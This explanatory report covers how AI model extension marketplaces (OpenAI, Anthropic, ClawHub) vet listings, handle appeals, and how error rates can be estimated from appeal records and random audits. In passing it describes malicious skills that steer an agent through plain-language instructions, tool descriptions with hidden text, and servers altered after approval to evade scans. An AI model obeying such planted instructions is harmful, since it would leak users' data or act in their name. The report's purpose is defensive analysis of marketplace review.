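# Error Rates and Appeals in the Review of Third-Party AI Assistants

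## How marketplaces for AI assistants review, remove and reinstate listings

Outside developers build extensions for AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies behind the assistants run marketplaces, often called directories, where users find these extensions, much as they find apps in a phone's app store. Each third-party product in a marketplace is a listing, which may be a skill, an MCP server or a plugin. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an AI agent how to do a task. An MCP server is an outside service that gives an assistant tools and data through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for such connections. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls these servers connectors. A plugin is a package that can combine skills and MCP connections so that the developer submits them as one product.

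These extensions run with access to the user's tools and data. When OpenClaw introduced virus scanning on its marketplace, ClawHub, it warned that a malicious skill could leak private information, run commands or send messages in the user's name. Marketplace operators therefore screen what developers submit. They can reject a listing before publication, remove it after publication, or place a hold, which temporarily blocks a listing or an update while they check it. A developer who thinks the operator made a mistake can usually appeal, and the operator reinstates the listing if the appeal succeeds.

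Marketplaces differ considerably in how much they check a listing before the public can use it. OpenAI reviews a plugin before it goes live, whereas Anthropic by default publishes a connector after an automated scan. ClawHub is open to any publisher and relies mostly on scanners to label or block submissions.

### One plugin's path through OpenAI's review

OpenAI's developer guide, *Upload and submit your plugin*, uses an invented example called Acme Notes, a plugin that searches and summarizes the notes in a user's workspace. Acme Notes is a convenient example for illustrating the process.

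OpenAI first verifies the developer's identity, as either a person or a business, and displays the verified name in the directory. According to its *Remote MCP server review requirements*, OpenAI rejects any plugin published under an unverified name, regardless of its quality.

Next the developer uploads the plugin as a ZIP file, and automated checks run over the listing text and any skills. If the plugin uses an MCP server, the developer connects it and proves control of the web domain by posting a token there, and OpenAI scans the server's tools. Acme Notes has two tools, one to search notes and one to read them. Every tool has labels, called annotations, that record whether it only reads data, whether it can do something irreversible such as deleting a file, and whether it reaches the open internet. ChatGPT's safeguards use these labels, so a wrong label can affect how the safeguards work.

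Developers cannot submit until they have fixed any setup and validation errors and the required skill scans have finished successfully. They may submit despite other scan findings, and the review team then decides whether those findings are correct.

For a plugin with an MCP server, OpenAI asks for exactly five positive test cases, three negative ones, a video walkthrough, and a login to a test account with sample data. A positive case for Acme Notes pairs a prompt about notes on a product launch with the tool that should run and the result it should return. In one of the five, the workspace has no matching notes, and the plugin should report that it found none. The negative cases are requests that the plugin should not carry out: transferring $100 to another account, deleting all the user's notes, and showing a workspace that the user cannot access. A plugin made only of skills needs no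 test cases or video.

OpenAI documents the review itself in less detail than the steps before it. The submission guide mentions a "review team", but the review requirements state only that there may be "automated scans or manual reviews". OpenAI gives no estimate of how long a decision takes and declines requests to speed one up. It does list common grounds for rejection: the reviewer could not connect to the server, or could not log in because the account required a code sent by text message; a test case gave the wrong result; the plugin returned personal data that its privacy policy does not disclose; or an annotation did not match what the tool does. A plugin can therefore be rejected because the password on its test account has expired, so anyone who uses the number of rejections to measure danger will also be counting harmless faults.

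Once OpenAI approves a plugin, the developer chooses when to publish it. Users can then find it by searching for its name or following a direct link. The directory's main pages show only the plugins that OpenAI selects for what it calls enhanced distribution, which developers cannot request, so an approved plugin can still have very few visitors.

OpenAI continues to check plugins after publication, scanning each plugin's MCP server daily and judging each tool separately. In the company's example, a developer adds a tool called create_note, changes search to accept a folder, and deletes archive_note. The deleted tool disappears at the next scan. If create_note passes and the changed search does not, users get create_note and keep search under its old definition, without the folder option. OpenAI does not count an unfinished check as approval, even if it has found no problems so far.

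OpenAI openly describes a gap in this scheme. The company stores each tool's definition (its description, inputs and annotations) but not the program behind it, which stays on the developer's server. The developer can change that program, and what it returns, without a new scan or submission as long as the published definition still fits. Changes on the server also take effect before any scan can discover them, so approval is a better guide to a tool's description than to its later behavior.

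### What an appeal at OpenAI involves and costs

Developers can appeal OpenAI's rejection of a plugin by replying to the rejection email and explaining why the decision should be reconsidered. They can appeal a removal the same way. They can instead fix the problems described in the feedback and resubmit the plugin, which starts a new review.

When a dispute concerns a tool that is already live, the developer's dashboard shows the finding, the held update and the definition currently in use, next to an Appeal button. An appeal sends all the held tool changes from that scan to the review team together. Automatic tool updates pause while the appeal is open, so a developer who wants to change something in the meantime has to withdraw the appeal, update the server and request a new scan. OpenAI advises that if the finding is valid, correcting it is usually faster than appealing. That is sensible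 advice in such cases, but a developer whose tools were wrongly flagged has to choose between freezing the plugin's tools during an appeal and editing them to pass the scan. Some will edit them, and those mistaken findings will never be appealed.

Fixes that don't change the tool definitions presumably still reach users during an appeal, since tool calls always run on the developer's live server. The appeal covers held tool changes but not the rest of the package, the authentication setup or the instructions that the server's tools share.

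OpenAI reserves the right to reject or remove any plugin "at any time and for any reason without notice". Its grounds for removal include inactivity and instability as well as policy breaches. According to its general enforcement page, *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company "may" notify the affected person with details and reasons, but it does not commit to doing so. It does promise to reverse an enforcement action when an appeal succeeds, and it warns that misuse of the complaints process can lead to enforcement action.

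The plugin procedure is replacing an older one for custom GPTs, which OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* describes as versions of ChatGPT configured for a specific purpose. Custom GPTs were for some years the main thing that outsiders could publish in ChatGPT, but OpenAI is now retiring them in favor of plugins. Personal accounts can no longer create or publish them, and creation ended in the affected Enterprise workspaces on October 26, 2026. The standard retirement date for those workspaces is December 11, 2026. Workspaces that have an approved deferral or fall under FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services, have until February 28, 2027. According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, a public GPT is retired on the date set for the workspace that made it, even if the person using it has a personal account.

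Until then, the older appeal process remains in place. OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing* covers cases where the company decides that a GPT may break its brand guidelines or usage policies and blocks the owner from sharing it. The owner can edit the GPT and try again, or appeal through a link in the notification email, with a web form as a fallback. During the appeal, the owner may still be able to use the GPT privately but cannot edit, update or share it. Canceling the appeal lets the owner edit it again. The page has a section on denied appeals, but its text is an exact copy of the paragraph on approved ones, so it doesn't explain what an owner can do after a denial.

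In both systems, appealing has a disadvantage that accepting the decision does not. The freeze has a practical reason, since a reviewer cannot easily judge a product that changes during the review. But OpenAI already stores a snapshot of the disputed tool definitions, so it is less obvious why the freeze has to cover every other tool in the plugin.

### Anthropic publishes first and looks harder later

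When a developer submits a connector to Anthropic's directory, Anthropic scans it for policy compliance and, by default, lists it with the label Community. Some listings then go through a slower review, in which people run a functional test of each tool, and afterward carry the label Verified. An automated assessment selects listings for this review based on their usefulness to Claude's users. Developers don't have to apply or do anything else to be considered.

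That gives the most careful human review to products that many people are likely to want. This is a reasonable way to protect the largest number of users, though a dangerous connector with a small audience could stay at the Community level for a long time. People also review some submissions for reasons other than usefulness, which Anthropic does not specify in its submission guide, and a connector that sends different customers to different server addresses can go live only with the Verified label.

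The criteria are the same for both labels, and many are unusually concrete. Anthropic rejects a tool that mixes safe requests, which only fetch data, with unsafe ones, which change it. Explaining the difference in the tool's description does not help, and the developer has to split the tool. Names must not exceed 64 characters. A tool fails if it answers a valid request with only "Internal Server Error". Descriptions may not tell Claude to call software the user didn't ask for or to fetch instructions from elsewhere, and they may not contain hidden or encoded text. Developers can check most of this before submitting, and the submission portal automatically flags missing titles and annotations.

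Developers can see their submission's status and reviewer feedback in the portal. The submission guide gives an email address for escalating disputes but sets out no separate appeal stage like OpenAI's. Under its directory terms, Anthropic has no obligation to list anything and may remove software "at any time for any reason" without liability. The examples it gives include user complaints, security concerns and changes to its own policy. The policy itself describes a milder practice, in which ongoing reviews may lead Anthropic to ask a developer to address a problem as a condition of staying listed.

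### ClawHub labels what it doubts

OpenClaw's scanning system for ClawHub bundles each newly published skill into a file, computes the file's fingerprint, and looks it up at VirusTotal, a service that pools the verdicts of many malware scanners. If VirusTotal has no analysis on record, the system sends it the whole bundle for a new one, in which a language model reads the skill's instructions and scripts and summarizes what they do. Originally, the system automatically approved skills judged benign, immediately blocked downloads of those judged malicious, and left suspicious ones available with a warning on their pages. It also rescanned all active skills daily, in case one had become malicious.

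In the same announcement, OpenClaw told publishers to expect some false positives and gave an email address for reporting wrongly flagged skills. It also acknowledged that a skill that uses plain language to get an agent to do something harmful would not trigger a virus signature.

OpenClaw's *Security Audits* now lists an expanded set of statuses: Pass, Review, Warn and Malicious, plus Pending for unfinished audits and Error for those that could not be completed. A separate risk level records how much power a release would have if it worked exactly as intended. For example, a skill that publishes posts to a user's account might get Review with medium risk. OpenClaw says this is not an accusation. The skill appears to do what it promises, but it can act on the account. The audit combines VirusTotal's data with a tool called SkillSpector and OpenClaw's own analysis, and mainly checks whether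 the skill's name, description, requested permissions and actual content are consistent. Many useful tools need passwords or run commands, so neither is strong evidence of a problem.

OpenClaw can place a moderation hold in serious cases. According to its *Moderation and Account Safety*, a hold can apply to a single listing or to a publisher, whose future releases may then start out hidden. One bad finding can therefore affect products that no scanner has flagged. OpenClaw lifts a hold when someone confirms a false positive, but it does not specify who must confirm it or how to request this.

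The advice to publishers has also changed. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* gave owners a command for requesting a new scan of a wrongly flagged skill and told them they might be able to appeal from the listing's own pages. The later guidance tells publishers whose release was flagged as malicious to download the scan results, fix the listing, raise the version number and upload it again. The appeal form in that guidance is for people who have lost access to their accounts. These steps suit a publisher who made an error, but one whose skill was harmless has to work out which harmless feature set off the scanner and change the skill to avoid it.

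A mistaken warning label does less harm than a mistaken rejection. If ClawHub wrongly labels a good skill as suspicious, the publisher loses some users but can point to the public findings in reply, whereas a good plugin that OpenAI wrongly rejects is left out of the directory.

### What developers have reported

Posts on OpenAI's developer forum give some idea of how developers experienced the review process during 2026. The posts are anecdotes, and developers who got a quick approval had little reason to write one. Outsiders also cannot check the complaints against OpenAI's records.

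Developers repeatedly report rejections that come without reasons. In *App rejected after a month with no explanation*, _millie.on described waiting about a month and then finding the word "Rejected" in the dashboard, with no email or explanation. OpenAI's support account recommended replying to the rejection email, which the developer had not received. The developer wrote to support instead and learned that support staff could not see the review notes. They suggested fixing the app and resubmitting it. In *App rejected no rejection email / reason*, LaunchFast described much the same experience after a three-week wait. In *App rejected with no reason shown*, olivier_millier saw the status change to "Rejected" and then back to "Review" without a message either time.

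Some of this seems to happen because parts of OpenAI do not share records. Support told LaunchFast that any inquiry required a case ID. But in _millie.on's thread, an OpenAI staff member called the case ID "more of a historical artifact", because the review system runs on top of the company's trust and safety system and the number is hard to match to a submission. The staff member asked for a different identifier.

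Other developers were given a reason but could not act on it. In OpenAI's May 2026 thread *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, one developer had just received a fourth rejection of the same app, each after a wait of one to two weeks. The email mentioned a wrong annotation but didn't name the tool. Another had been told several times that the test cases failed, but reran them all successfully and found nothing in the server's logs to suggest that a reviewer had called it. The staff member running the thread acknowledged the problem and, as an interim measure, told developers to reply to the rejection email and ask for details. Some developers then reported that their replies bounced, so for a while they could not use the official route of appeal. Staff traced this to changes in the moderation process and a faulty mail setting, and fixed both while the thread was still active.

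OpenAI's current dashboard addresses part of that complaint. For automated findings, it shows the affected tool and the text that the scan evaluated. A human reviewer's reasons still come by email.

In the thread *I submitted an app, how long should the review process take?*, one developer reported submitting an app in December 2025 and receiving a rejection on March 2, 2026. Several others checked their server records and found that someone had tested their app within a day or two of submission, but then nothing happened for weeks. If that pattern was common, the time went into making decisions or notifying developers rather than testing. Nobody in the thread could explain the delay, though one reply, apparently from staff, suggested that months of silence probably meant a bug. An update to an existing app, also reported in the thread, took about eight days.

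Complaints rose again in the summer. A developer in *ChatGPT App Review Pending for 6+ Weeks, Is This Normal?* had been waiting since June 11, and others reported waits of two weeks, a month and two months. OpenAI's support account attributed the delays to a higher volume of submissions. In *Zio plugin review remains pending*, it added that it could not speed up a review or give a timeline.

Slow review also affects products that have already passed. In May, a developer in *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps* was hesitating to make many small improvements to approved apps. Automatic tool updates should have eased that since, at least for changes on the server, but they have brought other problems. Topics on OpenAI's forum from October concern rejected plugins whose developers could not upload a corrected file, and one from November concerns a published plugin with the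 rescan function disabled, leaving developers in both situations unable to comply or move on.

### The four outcomes of a decision

Whatever the procedure, a decision about a listing can turn out in four ways.

| | The listing broke no rule | The listing broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Marketplace approves it or leaves it up** | Correct approval | False negative |
| **Marketplace rejects, removes or flags it** | False positive | Correct refusal |

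If the Acme Notes plugin does just what its description promises, but OpenAI rejects it because a scanner mistook its read-only search tool for one that alters data, the rejection is a false positive. A false negative would occur if the plugin secretly copied every note to a third party and OpenAI approved it because the reviewer, who tried eight test cases on sample data, saw nothing odd.

Both terms are defined relative to a marketplace's rules. A plugin that links to a subscription checkout breaks one of OpenAI's rules, so rejecting it is correct even if the plugin is useful and harmless. Rejecting a plugin because its test account requires a text-message code is also correct. If the login worked but the reviewer mistyped the password, the rejection would be a false positive.

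The table's four categories are harder to apply over time. A connector can satisfy every rule on the day of the review and break one a month later, when its owner changes the code behind it. The listing is then a false negative even though no reviewer erred, which is the argument for the daily scans at OpenAI and ClawHub. A hold on a good update is a temporary false positive, and the harm depends on how long it lasts. A plugin stuck in the queue for two months fits none of the four categories because nobody has decided on it, though the delay is hard for its developer to tell from a rejection.

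The two errors also differ in who notices them. A wrongly rejected developer knows as soon as the marketplace notifies them. When the marketplace approves a bad listing, only the developer who benefits is sure to know, and users find out late or never.

### Mistaken decisions and arbitrary ones

Developers who call a rejection unfair may mean that the decision was wrong or that they cannot see the reasons for it. It helps to treat these as separate complaints.

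A marketplace's decision is mistaken if it got the facts wrong or misapplied a rule that was clear enough. The developer whose server logs contained no record of test calls was alleging an error of fact. A marketplace would misapply a rule if it labeled a tool "open world", OpenAI's term for one that reaches public or open-ended destinations, merely because the developer hosts it on the internet. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* rule out that reading, because a tool confined to a private workspace may be marked "false" for this label wherever its server is located.

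A decision is arbitrary when the rule is too vague to settle the case, when the marketplace treats similar cases differently, or when it gives no reason. An arbitrary decision may well be correct. For example, OpenAI could have had good reasons for rejecting _millie.on's app, even though the developer had no way to learn them. A reviewer can also explain a decision fully and still be wrong.

Many of the rules are vague. OpenAI requires that plugins "serve a clear purpose", that they be responsive and that results be "accurate and relevant". Anthropic asks that the tokens a tool call uses, meaning the amount of text the model has to process, be "roughly commensurate" with the importance of the task. These are reasonable aims, but they are harder to apply than a 64-character limit on names. Two honest reviewers can disagree about whether a plugin meets them, and there may then be no fact about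 whether it broke the rule. Without such a fact, a rejection can't be classed as a false positive. One can still measure how often reviewers agree with one another, but that differs from how often they are right.

Unequal treatment is harder to spot from outside, because an outsider has to compare the decisions on two similar listings. The written rules leave room for it. OpenAI supports server addresses that vary by customer only for "trusted developers with whom we have an established relationship", and publishes no criteria for deciding who is trusted. Anthropic excludes several uses from its directory unless it has given written permission. Such exceptions may have good reasons, such as a developer's record of secure operation. But a developer without an exception cannot tell whether the obstacle is the product or the lack of a contact at the company.

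Contradictory documents have a similar effect. In May 2026 OpenAI began requiring developers to explain each tool annotation, hoping to prevent avoidable rejections. Its plugin guidelines now state that these explanations are no longer required, but its review requirements still specify what they should contain. The submission guide directs developers to contact support if they want to change a server's address, while the review requirements state that they must create a new plugin if the host name changes.

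The distinction between mistaken and arbitrary decisions matters because appeals are meant to correct mistakes. OpenAI asks for "a clear rationale and any new information", and a developer who knows the disputed fact can supply both. A developer who was given no reason for the decision can only insist in general terms that the plugin is fine. Hearing more appeals does little about arbitrary decisions, so marketplaces need tighter rules and should give reasons that developers can answer, even where the law doesn't require reasons.

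A clause that allows removal for any reason is not evidence that the company removes listings without reason, and a marketplace that finds a listing stealing credentials needs to remove it before notifying the developer. But OpenAI acknowledges in the same guidelines that developers expect "a fair and transparent process", and the clause does not oblige the company to provide one.

### Safety rules and commercial rules

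Reviewers use a single process to enforce rules with quite different purposes, many of which protect users. OpenAI, for example, forbids plugins from collecting passwords, payment-card data or health records. It also bans tool descriptions that conceal what the tool does or override the platform's safeguards, and it bans malware and stalkerware from the directory.

Other rules limit how developers may earn money from plugins. Plugins may sell physical goods, but they may not sell subscriptions, digital content, tokens, credits or any other digital goods, whether directly or through an upsell from a free version. They may not carry advertisements. If a feature of Acme Notes needs a paid plan, the plugin may explain this to the user and link to a page that describes the plans, but not to a page where the user can buy one. A developer may not make a feature worse or more expensive inside ChatGPT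 than it is on the company's own website.

Some rules serve both purposes, and the purpose of others is unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude software that transfers money, which is easy to defend as protection against fraud. Anthropic also excludes software that uses AI models to generate images, video or audio, while allowing diagrams and design work, and says only that it may revisit such restrictions. OpenClaw prohibits publishers from manipulating discovery and popularity figures on ClawHub, which keeps competition fair and makes it harder for a malicious skill to look trusted.

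OpenAI's requirement that listings offer functionality its own products lack is more awkward. It spares users a directory full of duplicates, but it also makes OpenAI decide whether an outside product competes with its own, and the standard changes whenever the company adds a feature.

A missed violation does more harm under a rule against theft than under a rule about sales. If a reviewer overlooks a prohibited checkout link, the marketplace can correct the mistake a week later with little harm done, but that would be too late for an instruction that sends the user's passwords to a stranger. A wrongful rejection harms the developer about as much under either rule, but the justification for risking one is much stronger when the rule guards against theft. A marketplace that records a rejection without the rule behind it cannot tell whether it took that risk to prevent theft or to stop a prohibited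 sale.

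## Estimating how often review gets it wrong

A marketplace can count the listings it removed, the appeals it received and the decisions it reversed, but its mistakes are harder to count because it mostly learns of the ones that somebody contests. To find out how many decisions fall into each of the four outcomes above, someone has to recheck decisions that nobody contested.

Companies tend to publish the counts that are easiest to collect, and readers then treat ratios between them as error rates. Even these ratios are sometimes hard to calculate. HIIG, a Berlin research institute for internet and society, found that the transparency reports platforms publish under EU law often list moderation decisions and user complaints without linking the two.

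### Three ratios from an appeal record

Call the number of removals in some period D, the appeals against them A, and the reversals R. People usually quote one of these:

- Appeal rate = A ÷ D
- Overturn rate = R ÷ A
- Reversals as a share of all removals = R ÷ D

The share of removals reversed on appeal equals the appeal rate multiplied by the overturn rate. Suppose a marketplace removes 1,000 listings, receives 50 appeals and grants 10 of them. Its appeal rate is 5%, its overturn rate is 20%, and it reverses 1% of its removals. Even if it decided every appeal correctly, the share of removals that were wrong could be anywhere from 1%, if all 950 unappealed removals were right, to 96%, if all of them were wrong.

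Each ratio is easy to misread. A low appeal rate doesn't necessarily mean that developers accept the decisions, because those who never receive the rejection email won't know to appeal. The overturn rate covers only the decisions that developers thought worth contesting, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are careless. The reversal share counts every unappealed removal as correct, so the marketplace in the example could truthfully announce that 99% of its removals stood.

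*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, describes what happens when a company defines its accuracy as the share of decisions not overturned. The appeal record can then never contradict the accuracy figure, and the company can improve the figure by granting fewer appeals. EU reporting rules leave room for this definition because they require companies to report accuracy without specifying what to compute it from.

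### Anthropic's account bans

Anthropic publishes all three counts for one kind of decision, banning user accounts. These accounts belong to people and organizations that use Claude, so the figures don't measure how well Anthropic reviews listings in its connector directory. The counts are large, though, and the same arithmetic would apply to listings.

For January to June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. About 3.5% of bans led to an appeal. Reversals were 10.6% of appeals and 0.37% of bans. Treating either of these last two percentages as the share of bans that were wrong requires further assumptions.

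The share of all bans that were wrong is an average over the appealed and the unappealed bans, weighted by their numbers:

wrong share of all bans = 3.5% × wrong share of appealed bans + 96.5% × wrong share of unappealed bans

Suppose Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, so that 10.6% of the appealed bans were wrong. The error rate across all bans would then be 0.37% if every unappealed ban was right, and 10.6% if unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones. The true rate lies between those figures as long as unappealed bans were wrong no more often than appealed ones. That would mean between 42,000 and about 1.2 million accounts were wrongly banned.

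The lower end is more reliable than the upper end. It holds regardless of who appeals, because each correct reversal proves one mistake. Agarwal and colleagues write, "Selection makes a bound loose; it cannot reverse it." But each reversal must concern a ban from the same period, nobody can count the same ban twice, and the reviewer must apply the original standard to the original evidence. A reversal made out of goodwill, or because the user supplied new information, does not prove that the ban was a mistake. If a quarter of Anthropic's reversals were of that kind, the lower end would fall to about 0.28%. A company can estimate that share by having reviewers judge a sample of granted appeals again without knowing the result.

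Anthropic doesn't say whether it matches reversals to bans from the same half-year. Late appeals against older bans probably add few reversals to the total, because Anthropic had banned only 1.45 million accounts in the previous six months. Appeals filed in June may affect the total more, since some were presumably still undecided when the period ended.

The upper end of the range depends on many more assumptions. If Anthropic's reviewers recognized only half of the wrongful bans appealed to them, about 21% of the appealed bans were wrong, which raises the upper end to that figure. It could be higher if wrongly banned users appealed less readily than rightly banned ones, perhaps because they opened another account or switched to a different chatbot. Wrongly banned users may instead appeal more readily, since someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to contest each ban,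 but this can't be assumed with confidence. Anthropic publishes no breakdown that would show which group appeals more readily. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says in its overview that Claude models working as classifiers detect violations, but the overview gives no error rate for them.

### Appeals are not a random sample

An experiment on Reddit shows how strongly the appeal process can affect the overturn rate. In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) worked with the volunteer moderators of r/pics, a community of over 29 million users. For four months in 2022, banned users were randomly assigned to one of two groups. The first could appeal in the ordinary way, by sending a message, while the second also had to fill in a form about their past behavior and the community's rules. Moderators saw appeals from the second group only after the user had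 completed the form, which typically took less than five minutes.

| | Message only | Message and form |
|---|---|---|
| Users who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |
| Granted, as a share of appeals seen | 11% | 32% |

The overturn rate of the appeals that moderators saw almost tripled, even though random assignment meant the original bans were about equally sound in both groups. Most people with weak cases did not complete the form. Atreja and colleagues checked this by training a simple model on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict success from the wording of the first message. Users with better predicted chances were more likely to complete the form. The difference between 48 and 42 granted appeals could easily be due to chance, but it is also consistent with a few deserving users having given up.

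The appeals granted on r/pics also illustrate the problem with the lower bound. The moderators considered whether a user had reflected on what they did, so they probably granted some appeals to forgive the user rather than to correct an error.

Marketplaces have their own obstacles to appeal. OpenAI's freeze on automatic tool updates most burdens developers who change their plugins often, and that burden has little to do with whether the finding was right. The mix of offenses also affects how often appeals succeed. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* (2026) attributes the low success rate of removal appeals to most of them concerning apps removed for fraud or illegality.

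### Appeal reviewers make mistakes too

Outside reviewers give some indication of what a company's own appeal process misses. Users in the EU can take a dispute with a social media platform to an independent body certified under the Digital Services Act. Appeals Centre Europe is one such body, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers decisions from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre disagreed with the platform in 52% of the nearly 600 cases about removed posts in which it could review the content. It disagreed in 35% of the cases about suspended accounts that it could review, but there were fewer than 150 of those.

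According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Outside bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. The higher figure could mean that internal reviewers often upheld bad decisions or that users with strong cases were more willing to go to an outside body, and the totals can't separate the two explanations.

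Counting rules can change these figures greatly. Appeals Centre Europe issues a default decision for the user when a platform fails to supply the disputed content within 30 days. It made 7,378 default decisions. In the cases it reviewed, it decided 1,714 against the platform and 1,193 in the platform's favor. The overturn rate is 59% for the reviewed cases but 88% with the defaults included. In a default case, the platform did not send the content, but its decision may still have been right. A marketplace that automatically reinstated listings whenever an appeal ran past a deadline would have the same problem.

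### The rise in Anthropic's overturn rate

Anthropic's 2026 figures look unusual compared with those for the three earlier half-years. The counts for the second half of 2024 come from Anthropic (2025), those for the first half of 2025 from a later edition of the same page (Anthropic, 2025), and those for the second half of 2025 from the January edition (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Reversals as share of bans |
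|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, bans and appeals both grew almost eightfold, but reversals grew about 25-fold. The obvious explanation, which may well be true, is that Anthropic banned more people by mistake as it expanded enforcement. The same numbers would also appear if appeal reviewers had become more lenient, or if they had become better at recognizing mistakes they used to miss, which would be good news.

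Anthropic may also have begun banning different kinds of accounts. Its report for the first half of 2025 mentions only violations of the Usage Policy, while the next one adds violations of its consumer and commercial terms and its policy on supported regions. The overturn rate was still just 3.3% in the half-year when the wider wording appeared, so the wording alone doesn't explain the rise. But Anthropic could have used the added grounds much more in 2026.

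A single incident could also account for much of it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug that more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. A change in the appeal form could have changed who appealed, as on Reddit, though the nearly constant appeal rate makes a large shift less likely. Anthropic could distinguish between these explanations by having the same people review random bans from both half-years under the same standard.

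### Auditing a random sample

A random audit avoids the selection problem because the marketplace picks cases for a second look at random instead of relying on developers to appeal. The marketplace makes two lists from the same period, one of rejections and removals and one of approvals, then draws a random sample from each and shuffles the samples together. Auditors receive each listing as it was at the time of the original decision, along with the rules then in force. They aren't told what the decision was or whether anyone appealed, because auditors who know that a colleague removed a listing tend to look for a reason to remove it.

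Blinding is not always complete. If the reviewer rejected a plugin because of a failed login or test case, the auditors need the record of that test, which largely gives away the outcome. An audit of connectors has to follow soon after the review, because the developer may change the program on the server after the decision, and the auditors would then be judging a different product.

Two people should judge each listing separately. In *MalSkills* (2026), which presents a scanner for malicious agent skills, two authors independently examined all 620 skills that the scanner had flagged and confirmed 400 as malicious. Both knew that the scanner had flagged every skill they examined, so this was not a blind audit, and it could not reveal violations that the scanner had missed.

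When the two auditors disagree about a case, it is better to count it as disputed, and report the error rate with and without such cases, than to have a third auditor break the tie. A tie-break gives a single total but hides how often the rules failed to settle a case, which matters when a rule asks for something like a "clear purpose". If both auditors think 20 of 400 removals were wrong and they disagree about another 12, the error rate is between 5% and 8%, depending on how many of the disputed removals are counted as wrong. Many disputed cases suggest that the marketplace should rewrite the rule before it retrains its reviewers.

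Even a careful audit can't detect a misreading that everyone at the company shares. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the original system, the appeal reviewers and the auditors may all have learned the same mistake, in which case the audit finds few errors and few appeals succeed. Auditors from outside the company can partly protect against this.

### How many listings to check

Suppose the auditors find that 20 of 400 randomly chosen removals were wrong. The estimated error rate is 5%, and the 95% interval (computed by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions) runs from about 3.3% to 7.6%, which is narrow enough to rule out a rate of 1% or 15%. If they audited 1,600 removals and again found 5% wrong, the interval would narrow to between 4.0% and 6.2%. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, regard estimating the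 error rate among removals as statistically simple.

The error rate among approved listings is harder to estimate, because violations there should be rare. If an audit of 1,000 approvals finds no violations, the true rate may still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, the chance of drawing 1,000 clean listings in a row is 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. In a registry of 65,175 approved listings, 0.3% is about 195 listings, so a marketplace could truthfully announce "no violations found in 1,000 checks" while still offering that many products that violate its rules.

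Measuring a rare problem precisely takes far more work than showing that it is rare. Wei and colleagues aim for an estimate within 20% of the true value, with 95% confidence. If one approved item in 1,000 breaks a rule, that precision would require about 96,000 random checks in a very large collection, by the standard formula. In the registry of 65,175 listings, it would require about 39,000 checks, more than half of the total.

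These calculations also assume that auditors recognize every violation they see. If they catch only four in five, a clean sample of 1,000 is compatible with a rate of almost 0.4%.

A marketplace has a minimum count of missed violations even before it audits anything. Agarwal and colleagues point out that confirmed user reports are the reverse of successful appeals, since each one proves a miss if the item and the rule have not changed since the original decision. Reports from researchers can serve the same purpose. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already had security checks, including ClawHub, but this count doesn't show how many others remain.

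Combining the two audits into a single accuracy score would be a mistake. Wei and colleagues built a simple keyword filter for toxic comments and ran it on 1.7 million comments, about 6% of them toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly, yet it found only a third of the toxic ones, and more than 40% of the comments it removed were harmless. The score was high because most comments were harmless and the filter did not remove them. Review in a marketplace with few bad listings would get a similarly misleadingly high score.

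### Checking risky listings more often

The number of checks falls considerably if auditors concentrate on listings where violations are likelier. They have to correct for this afterward by weighting each group according to its real size. Take the registry of 65,175 again, with invented results:

| Group | Listings | Audited | Violations found | Estimated violations in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
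| Runs scripts or asks for passwords | 5,175 | 500 | 15 (3%) | 155 |
| Everything else | 60,000 | 500 | 1 (0.2%) | 120 |

The weighted estimate for the whole registry is 275 violations, or 0.42%. Dividing 16 violations by 1,000 audits without applying the weights would overstate the rate as 1.6%, or more than 1,000 violations across the registry.

Each violation found in the risky group represents about ten listings, whereas the single violation found among ordinary listings represents 120. The estimate for ordinary listings is therefore very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 20 to 670 violations. So it would be unwise to leave ordinary listings out of the audit, even though auditors find no violation in almost every ordinary listing they check.

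Wei and colleagues suggest a more refined way of forming the groups. They train a classifier to score every item for risk and divide the items into equal-sized groups by score. People then label a small pilot sample from each group, and most of the remaining labeling goes to the groups where the pilot results were most mixed. In their simulations, the best version needed up to half as many labels as simple random sampling. A marketplace could use its existing scanner to produce the scores. A poor scanner would make the audit less efficient but not biased, because people still make the final judgments and every listing has a known chance of selection.

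### Audits that organizations have published

American health insurance provides a good model for auditing refusals. Private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans can require patients to get approval before treatment. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) drew a stratified random sample of 250 denials that 15 of the largest of these insurers issued during one week in June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every case file, and physicians examined the medical records in some. They found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

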